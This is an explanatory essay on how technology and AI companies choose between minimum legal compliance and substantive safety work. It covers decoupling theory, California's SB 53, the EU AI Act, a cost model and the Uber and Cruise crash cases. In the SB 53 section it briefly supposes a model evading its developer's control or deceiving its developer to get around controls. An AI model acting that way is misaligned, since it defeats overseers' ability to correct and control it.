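# Minimum Compliance and Substantive Safety Work in Technology Companies

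## What counts as minimum compliance and as substantive safety work

Technology companies do safety work partly because laws require it and customers and the public demand it. The work covers privacy, data security and the safety of workers and the public. At companies that build artificial intelligence, it also covers the risks of the AI models. Minimum compliance means doing only what a law or standard requires. Substantive safety work, whether or not a rule requires it, changes what a company builds, releases or stops, and so can reduce harm. Symbolic compliance means creating policies, job roles or documents that satisfy a rule without changing practice or risk.

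How far a company goes beyond a requirement is a separate question from whether its work reduces harm, so minimum compliance and substantive work are not opposite ends of one scale.

Safety work at AI companies takes a few standard forms. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. A responsible AI team is the staff assigned to work on fairness, transparency, privacy or safety in a company's AI products. Any of these can be substantive or symbolic, regardless of its name.

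### Four responses to one duty

Suppose a law requires an AI company to publish a risk assessment before it releases a model, and requires nothing else. The company might respond in any of these ways:

| What the company does | More than the law requires? | Can it change the model or the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to launch, then writes the assessment and publishes it on time | No | No |
| Writes a legally sufficient assessment, and a bad result can stop the launch | No | Yes |
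| Publishes an extra, voluntary report that nobody uses | Yes | No |
| Runs an extra, voluntary test, finds a fault and fixes it | Yes | Yes |

The late assessment is symbolic compliance. The assessment that can stop a launch is both minimum compliance and substantive safety work, because work the law requires can still reduce harm. Ranking companies by how much they do beyond the law would put the unused report above this assessment, even though the assessment does more to prevent harm.

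A safety assessment done after the company has decided to launch may look identical from outside to one that could have stopped the launch, with the same tests described in the same words. They differ in when the company made its decision and who could say no, and a published assessment might leave out both. Counting cancelled launches doesn't help much either, because a company whose models all passed a demanding review would have none.

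Work that can reduce harm does not always do so. The voluntary test might lead to a fix for a fault that no user would ever have met, while a worse fault goes unnoticed. Knowing whether harm fell requires a safety outcome, meaning a measured harm or failure such as an injury, a data breach or an emission. The number of tests a company ran measures only safety activity.

### Why policy, practice and purpose come apart

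Sociologists described the late assessment, in general form, long before AI companies existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts, programmes and policies) from the work people do there day to day. They argued that much formal structure comes from laws, professions and public opinion, which define what a proper organisation looks like. The prevailing theory held instead that organisations build formal structure because it coordinates work well. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that fits the definition gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure does anything useful. They called these shared definitions "myths", meaning that people take them for granted. Their examples included safety and pollution programmes.

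Once an organisation adopts an outside rule, following it closely often gets in the way of the work, because the rule is general and the work is particular. Different outsiders may also make conflicting demands. The organisation would lose support if it refused the rule, and it would also lose legitimacy if it admitted that its structure does not fit its work. Meyer and Rowan argue that it is easier to keep the structure and let the work diverge from it, which they called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. Goals become vague, and data on results disappear from view. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection continues as a ceremony, and outsiders often go along with this because a closer look would embarrass them as well.

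The theory also suggests where to expect decoupling. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car and find it defective, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Organisations whose output is hard to judge depend more on appearing to do things properly. A risk assessment for an AI model, like a graduate's education, seems harder to judge than a car.

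None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that people's confidence in ceremonial structures is usually sincere, and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. Their article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it cannot show how common decoupling is or what usually causes it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) later studied the causes in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drawing on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with the rest, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. A finding that a firm's compliance is symbolic therefore does not establish its motive.

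Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends had become more common and more important than the gap between policy and practice. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say, but the resulting practices still have no clear connection to their goals. Where that connection is unclear, Bromley and Powell expected internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue indefinitely, and resources to be diverted from core goals.

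An AI company could show this second kind of decoupling while acting in good faith. It might run every test in its safety framework on schedule and report the results honestly, even though the tests do not predict how its models fail in use. An auditor who compares practice with policy would find nothing wrong. Checking whether people follow the policy can reveal a policy-practice gap, but finding a means-ends gap requires measuring outcomes, which is usually slower and harder.

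For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly about strategic planning, a business practice that funders often demand. Of the 200, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Some had adopted planning without putting it into practice in any meaningful way, for lack of will or capacity. Others planned routinely, but it was unclear whether this contributed to the organisation's mission. The study supports the distinction between failing to carry out a practice and carrying it out without clear benefit, but its sample is mostly small charities, so it gives no rate that would apply to technology companies. Bromley and colleagues were also concerned with an organisation's own core goals, whereas a safety rule is meant to prevent harm, and a company can meet its own goals while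 failing to do that.

### The standards a company may face

"Minimum" only has meaning relative to a particular standard, and a company usually faces several. A law binds the company whether or not it agrees, and a public authority can penalise a breach. A government accepts an official code as one way of meeting the law, and companies choose whether to sign it. A technical standard, usually written by a standards body, sets out methods in more detail. Breaking a public pledge mainly damages the company's reputation. A company's own policy binds it internally for as long as the company keeps it.

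The same act can therefore be the minimum under one standard and well above the minimum under another. If a company's policy promises an outside test of every model but no law requires one, the test is minimum compliance under the policy and voluntary under the law.

Voluntary standards can also become legal requirements. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major AI developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the statute then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A legal framework document is one that a company writes to meet such a duty and that the state can penalise it for breaking. A voluntary safety policy is one that a company adopts by choice and can change on its own. Some AI companies keep the two as separate documents.

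### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The central concept is catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of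 a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes biased hiring software and leaked chat logs, however much harm they do.

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

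The second duty is to publish a transparency report before or when releasing a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information satisfies the duty. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

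Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

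Finally, no frontier developer may retaliate against staff responsible for such risks who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. A large one must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly ones to officers and directors. (A law firm's summary in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) extends the internal channel to all frontier developers, but the statute puts it only on the large ones.)

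The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. It applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance, fail to report an incident, or break their own framework. The last ground matters most here because the statute sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The company defines its own thresholds and mitigations, and the state can then enforce what the company wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, presents this as a deliberate choice to trust companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design the practices, while the state keeps the power to verify their claims. The report adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks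 in New York and Illinois.

A company that writes its assessment after deciding to launch has broken its framework and faces a fine if the framework promises that managers will review the assessment before they decide. If the framework is vaguer about the order, the same conduct may well be lawful.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies much more widely to general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, though the European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold. The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* is also broader, covering effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

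Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, in the wording of RGPD's *Article 55*. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* lists two remaining duties, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate makes this a different kind of law from SB 53. A European provider with inadequate safeguards can be in breach even if its paperwork is complete. In California, inadequate safeguards break the law only if the company's own framework promised better or its public statements were false.

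The Act does not specify in any detail how much mitigation is enough, but the Code of Practice gives some guidance. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must still meet their duties under the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

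In August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it complies on transparency and copyright in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is thus a choice about how to demonstrate compliance, and a refusal to sign is poor evidence of weak safety work.

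The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, and also for failing to supply information, carry out measures the Commission requests, or give access to a model for evaluation. It must take account of commitments under a code of practice when setting the amount. California's maximum for the same company would be $1 million per violation. A company can be liable under either law even if nobody was hurt.

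## Why a company stops at the legal minimum or goes beyond it

A fine is one of several costs that a company weighs when it decides how much safety work to do. The work itself costs money, and so does a product that fails. A simple model adds these up. Call the company's safety effort e. The company chooses the e that makes this sum as small as possible:

*C(e) + p(e)F + q(e)L*

A company keeps adding safety effort until the next step would cost more than it saves in expected penalties and losses. At that point, C′(e) = −p′(e)F − q′(e)L, where e is the level of effort and C is its cost, including staff time, computing and delayed sales. F is a penalty, and p is the chance of having to pay it. L is what a failure would cost the company, for instance in lawsuits and lost customers, and q is the chance of that failure. Extra effort raises C and lowers p and q.

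A company that falls short of a legal standard risks the fine F, and a company that meets it mostly does not, so p drops sharply at the standard and then stays nearly flat. Effort beyond the standard saves little in fines, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces q(e)L by enough to cover its cost. If L is small, the company stops at the minimum. If F is also small, or inspectors rarely come, the company may not meet the standard at all.

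### Harm to others, and work that inspectors can see

Harm to other people counts in the sum only when it affects the company through F or L. Suppose an extra test costs $500,000 and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure that would do $1 billion of damage, roughly the property loss at which SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic, and would cost the company itself $200 million. The test is worth $1 million counting everyone's losses but only $200,000 to the company, so the company skips it. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine for skipping it would raise the test's value to the company to $300,000, still less than the test costs.

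Effort falls short in this way whenever the harm exceeds L and penalties do not make up the difference. The difference tends to be largest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For the same reason, a small startup may have less to lose from a large accident than a rich company does.

The model also shows why effort goes into paperwork. A company can put effort into documents, d, or into changes to the product, s. If inspectors read only documents, the chance of a penalty, p(d), depends on the documents, while the chance of a failure, q(s), depends on the product changes. The company then writes documents to avoid the fine, F, and changes the product to avoid the loss from a failure, L. If legislators double the fine, the company has a reason to write more documents but no new reason to change the product. Where the same few engineers do both jobs, a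 higher fine could even take time away from the product. The model therefore produces symbolic compliance without anyone intending to deceive. It does separate the two kinds of work too sharply, since people who write an honest assessment sometimes find a fault while doing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion is about to release an AI model. Its safety framework promises an assessment before release, but finishing the assessment would cause a delay that costs 1% of one week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. Suppose also that skipping the assessment carries a 10% chance of a penalty, and that finishing it removes that chance.

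| | SB 53 maximum, one violation | 3% of annual turnover (EU cap) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $0.1 million | $60 million |
| Cost of the delay | $3.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Chance of penalty at which the delay pays for itself | None: a certain fine is still cheaper | About 0.6% |

On these numbers, the European fine gives the company a strong financial reason to wait, while the Californian one gives it almost none. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Even the original maximum would have meant an expected fine of only $1 million. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 instead capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's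 SB 53* explains. If the model in the example had used $500 million of computing, the first-violation cap would have been $50 million and the expected fine $5 million, enough to justify the delay.

The illustration is heavily simplified. It has no q(e)L term, so it leaves out the chance that the assessment would have caught a costly fault. It assumes the maximum fine in both places and counts only one violation. The company would need to commit about 38 violations, each with the same 10% chance of a fine, for the expected Californian penalty to match the cost of the delay. The two authorities may well enforce at different rates. The delay might cost almost nothing if customers wait, or far more than 1% of a week's revenue if a rival releases first. A fine also brings bad publicity, and a company that sells in both places may have to answer to both authorities.

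### Neighbours and the "social licence"

Many companies do more than such a calculation of fines would predict. Pulp mills are a demanding place to study why, because they sell a commodity, compete hard and profit only intermittently, so their environmental managers have to fight for money. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) examines 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that all made bleached pulp with the same technology. It draws on about 70 interviews with mill managers, head offices, regulators, activists and others. The sample was not random, since some mills were chosen for a particularly good reputation and others for an average or poor one.

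For two water pollutants, the nine North American mills with usable permit limits released, on average, 37% of what their permits allowed. Part of this gap is ordinary caution about fines. Discharges fluctuate and equipment breaks, so a mill that aims exactly at its limit will sometimes exceed it. Gunningham and colleagues compare the margin to driving 5 mph below the speed limit on a well-policed highway. In the model, p keeps falling for a while after the company meets the standard.

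Other spending is harder to explain by the fear of fines. One mill spent $13 million on an odour control system that the law did not require. It had been getting 300 to 350 complaints a year, and had received about 50 so far that year when researchers interviewed its managers. "The driver is to pacify the community," the managers said. Gunningham and colleagues describe this as meeting the terms of a social licence, which is how far local communities and wider society accept a company and its activities.

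Losing that acceptance costs money. Managers at a mill with poor community relations faced strong local opposition to a new waste site, and might have had to ship the waste to a distant one at much greater cost. Complaints can also raise the chance of a penalty. An Australian regulator seemed to prosecute over odour only when enough people had complained. In New Zealand, a law let individuals challenge a mill's permit, which gave neighbours the power to cause costly delays to new projects, possibly for years. The provision set no new limit on pollution, but mills there reported becoming much more responsive.

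Gunningham and colleagues also compared two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies. The mill with exemplary environmental performance stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and close to several environmental groups. The mill that lagged behind was the main employer in an isolated company town, though it seems to have had more money to spend. This is only one pair, and the researchers could not measure how intense the social pressure was, so their evidence on its effect is qualitative. Pressure also did not always work, as one company stonewalled an active and angry local community, apparently on instructions from head office.

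The social licence depends heavily on what people can notice. Anyone near a mill can smell it. Dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, became a public cause only after chemists could detect low levels of it and the public already knew it was dangerous. An AI company's neighbours have no similar way to notice a weak test for misuse. Social pressure may also be weaker in some industries. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) later studied trucking and found, as the title of *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* indicates, that social pressure was insufficient there.

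### Customers and business partners

Customers can press for safety more directly than neighbours can, since they can buy elsewhere. One of the American pulp mills cut chlorinated pollutants far more than the rest because European customers worried about dioxin in diapers. Most pulp buyers, though, cared more about the paper's cost, brightness and strength. A Canadian firm invested early in chlorine-free bleaching, expecting customers to pay extra for the result, but they did not and the mill lost money.

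In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI startups in early 2021 about what they had given up for their ethical principles. Of the 3,790 startups they contacted, 225 (6%) responded. Of the startups in the summary figures, 58% had a set of AI principles. Because of those principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had dropped training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one of these steps, but a large minority had taken none.

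Startups that had a data-sharing arrangement with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely than other startups to have turned down business on principle, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. A plausible reason, which Impink (2024) gives in *AI Startups and Ethics*, is that a startup's biased product may also put its larger partner at risk. Impink adds that startups have no slack resources, so dropping data or refusing a sale hurts them more than it would hurt an established company.

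Bessen and colleagues used statistical methods to correct for who responded and to compare similar startups, but they claim to show only correlations. Startups that already cared about ethics may have found it easier to attract large partners. The respondents were describing their own ethics, and a founder who had never thought about the subject had little reason to fill in the survey. The results on investors were mixed, and funding had little clear relation to whether a startup took costly steps.

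Customers and investors can also push companies toward less careful work. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups in the United States. One described choosing whichever measure of accuracy gave a figure of 90% or more, because people who saw a 9 did not ask what it measured. Another had trained his models on more varied data so they would work in more cases. His accuracy figures then looked worse than those of competitors who used narrower data, and his company lost credibility. The buyers wanted a good product, but by judging it on its accuracy figure they rewarded less careful work.

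### Future rules and lawsuits

A company that expects a rule may act before it is adopted. Early action can help persuade legislators that they need not regulate, or give them a working example to copy, ideally one that suits the company. It can also make the eventual change cheaper. The model represents these benefits by counting future penalties and costs along with today's.

Expectations can be wrong, however. Gunningham and colleagues retell the case of Champion, a paper company that spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina, partly to manage the risk of stricter rules. The mill cut its chlorinated emissions far below the level the federal rule eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999.

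Experience with one law may make a company more willing to act on the next problem. In the startup survey, companies that had dealt with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of those principles. A compliance officer and a record of what data the company holds would plausibly make it easier to do more. But the survey counted deleting data for GDPR as experience with the law, so some startups may have reported the same deletion twice, once as GDPR experience and once as a result of their AI principles.

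Legal liability raises L. If people harmed by a product can sue for the full damage, the company bears that loss itself and the shortfall in the model disappears. In practice, those people must first discover the harm, trace it to a particular company and persuade a court. Bessen and colleagues noted that liability for biased AI products could grow once courts had ruled on it, so a company might reasonably prepare for a larger L than it faces now. An American mill manager said the threat of lawsuits from the community was one of the things that helped him get money from his own management.

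### Staff and leaders

Engineers with scarce skills can leave a company if they object to its products, and replacing them is expensive. Impink lists employees, some trained in ethics, among the groups that press startups for more ethical AI. The need to recruit and keep staff probably matters most where skilled people have many job offers, and it gives employees influence only over the problems they know and care about.

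Safety work can also improve the product. Ohio State's *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* describes an early 2023 survey completed by 75 data governance officials at US companies. The main way they said AI governance created value was by improving product quality, which surprised the researchers. Officials who run these programmes have an interest in thinking them useful. Still, a review that catches a fault before release can reduce repair costs, and a company with a settled way of deciding which uses of data are acceptable may approve a good project sooner.

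Some leaders want to avoid doing harm, whether or not it pays. One entrepreneur whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed had refused client requests on principle and was looking for investors who would accept lost sales for the sake of the same values. Most of the entrepreneurs welcomed privacy law because it matched their beliefs about personal autonomy, and several saw it as a competitive advantage, though one company had temporarily avoided the stricter markets, including the European Union.

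The entrepreneurs took a very different view of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical AI products. Nearly all who discussed FDA approval found it legally or financially burdensome, though they agreed that patients needed protection. One company moved away from AI products that its founder thought could save lives, towards a business she considered more profitable but less useful. Others worked in regulatory grey areas or looked for loopholes. Privacy rules and FDA approval differ both in cost and in how well they fit the entrepreneurs' values, so the interviews don't show which of these differences mattered more. They do suggest that people who sincerely support a rule's purpose will still avoid the rule when compliance threatens their company's survival.

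A company that exceeds the legal minimum out of conviction may also do less after its leadership changes. After the Canadian mill lost money on chlorine-free pulp, the company replaced its managing director with one who returned to short-term financial targets. The mill still remained a leader on most measures of effluent control, perhaps because it had already paid for the equipment.

### Competition and the case for a legal floor

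Some safety work is worthwhile for a company only if its competitors do it too. Suppose each of two rivals could run a test that costs $4 million and saves it $8 million in expected losses. A company with no competitor would run the test. But if only one of the two runs it, that company loses $10 million in sales to its faster rival. Each company is then better off skipping the test whatever the other does, because skipping avoids losing sales to a rival that skips and wins sales from a rival that tests. So both skip it, and each ends up $4 million worse off than if a law had required both to test.

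The argument holds only if the test is worth more to the company than it costs. If the test saved only $3 million in expected losses, neither company would want to run it, even if the other had to run it too. The law would then have to rely on penalties.

Gunningham and colleagues saw a similar competitive problem in the pulp industry. Investors and lenders discouraged very costly environmental measures that did not raise profits, unless regulation made competitors spend as well. In British Columbia, a 1991 rule required mills to eliminate chlorinated discharges by the end of 2002. The highest discharge among the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998, a much larger fall than in the United States, which had no such rule. The Canadian mills also exported more to Europe, where buyers wanted cleaner paper, so the fall cannot be credited to the rule alone.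 In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham concluded from the same 14 mills that stricter rules and growing political pressure had brought large improvements over 30 years. The mills' performance had also become more alike, as one would expect if rising minimum standards had forced the worst mills to improve.

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made the competitive argument when it endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law. It warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It argued that mandatory disclosure would let developers compete on equal terms. Anthropic also preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to the technical mandates in the previous year's bill and approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

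But a company may support a rule because it already meets it. Anthropic wrote in the same endorsement that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. For such a company the law adds little to C, while a competitor that publishes less has to do more to comply. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and a company can gain from it even if the rule makes nobody safer. HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* uses the experience of PerceptIn, an autonomous driving startup, to make the related argument that complex rules favour established firms that can afford to comply.

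That complaint has limited force against SB 53, because developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter duties. Anthropic also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, so the law would not have burdened its largest competitors much either. The endorsement probably reflects some sincere concern and some self-interest. Support for a rule that required expensive changes at Anthropic itself would be better evidence of conviction. Anthropic did ask for future rules to require more detail about tests and mitigations, but this is only slight evidence because it already publishes much of this kind of information.

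A company's motive matters less than how much the law requires. A rule that requires only what careful companies already do can still stop them from doing less under pressure. But under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework, so a competitor could promise little, comply fully and still release models sooner than a company that had promised more.

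## How safety work changes after a public failure

After a serious failure, a company can lose customers, investors, staff and the goodwill of regulators, on top of any fine or damages. In the model above, these reputational losses are part of L, the cost of a failure to the company. The company suffers them only if outsiders learn about the failure and blame the company. It may then respond by issuing a public statement, spending money, or changing how it works. A statement costs little, and spending reduces harm only if it changes how the company works.

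A company's expected loss of reputation is *q × v × R*, where q is the chance of a failure, v is the chance that outsiders notice it and blame the company, and R is what the company loses if they do. If q is 1%, v is 50% and R is $200 million, the expected loss is $1 million. Halving q through safety work or halving v through secrecy would each reduce that loss by $500,000, but only the safety work would also protect other people.

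### A company's own reputation and its industry's

Competitors often share a reputation because outsiders cannot judge them separately. News of contaminated spinach, for example, hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with no contamination. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that many boats use and any of them can damage.

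In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King measured how the share prices of other American chemical companies moved in the five days after each of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal the figure rose to about 1.1%. The loss became negligible once the industry's trade association had launched Responsible Care, a programme of joint standards that began in late 1989 with emergency planning and outreach to neighbours.

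The improvement came because accidents at member companies now did less damage to everyone else. Membership gave a company no extra protection when another company had an accident, so companies that stayed out benefited as much as those that joined.

A shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason to agree on standards and a reason to let others do the work. Suppose a failure at any one of ten companies costs that company $200 million and each of the other nine $20 million. A precaution costs $300,000 and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. It saves the company that takes it only $200,000, so no company takes it alone. If all ten take it, the other nine companies' precautions save each company another $180,000, leaving it $80,000 ahead. But a company that drops out while the others carry on pays nothing and still saves the $180,000, which economists call free-riding.

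Trade associations have limited means of making members comply. Antitrust law restricts how they can punish members, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, began without outside auditors. Barnett and King could not determine why companies stayed in the program, though they mention anecdotes about large chemical companies pressing their suppliers to comply.

Barnett and King think losses fell because better communication reassured outsiders, though they did not measure the communication itself. The fall does not mean that the plants became safer. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that members cut pollution no faster than non-members. The paper's evidence covers one crisis and one programme, and only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. Even so, it is reasonable evidence that an industry can repair its reputation without reducing harm.

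### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

Individual cases show in more detail what companies change. Useful points of comparison are the safety structure that existed before the failure, what investigators found missing, what the company changed, and whether the change lasted.

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both the crash and the company and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

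Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Operators were not allowed to use phones, a policy called for drug tests, and cameras recorded operators at work. But supervisors seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the fatal crash.

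Uber had also removed protections from the cars. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its engineers switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

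The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash as the end of a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. Uber replied that it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety", as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported.

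By then Uber had apologised and made several safety changes. It stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and installed a system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away. The new software could predict that a pedestrian might cross the road anywhere, and it braked in time in Uber's own simulation of the crash. Uber also created a safety department, separate from the teams developing the cars, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

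These changes affected both the product and the conditions for testing it, so they count as substantive safety work. It is unclear whether they would have lasted. Uber told investigators in May 2019 that its new safety management system would take four to five years to introduce fully, but it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

### Cruise's handling of its 2023 crash

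Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, got into trouble largely for what it failed to tell people. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview regulators and were not asked to assess the safety of Cruise's cars.

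Unlike Uber, Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it involved too much manual work. Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded its crisis management team within a day of the crash. Federal rules required reports after one, ten and thirty days, and Cruise's managers had made a paralegal mainly responsible for writing them.

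Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's preoccupation with blame caused much of the damage. The first news stories blamed only the Cruise car and left out the human driver. To correct this, executives showed journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, but Cruise was still showing the same video that afternoon.

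More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging. Cruise's first two reports to federal regulators also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

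Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise paid to investigate, blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise had an interest in that conclusion, although the report is otherwise very critical. The conclusion also rests mainly on employees' recollections and company documents. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

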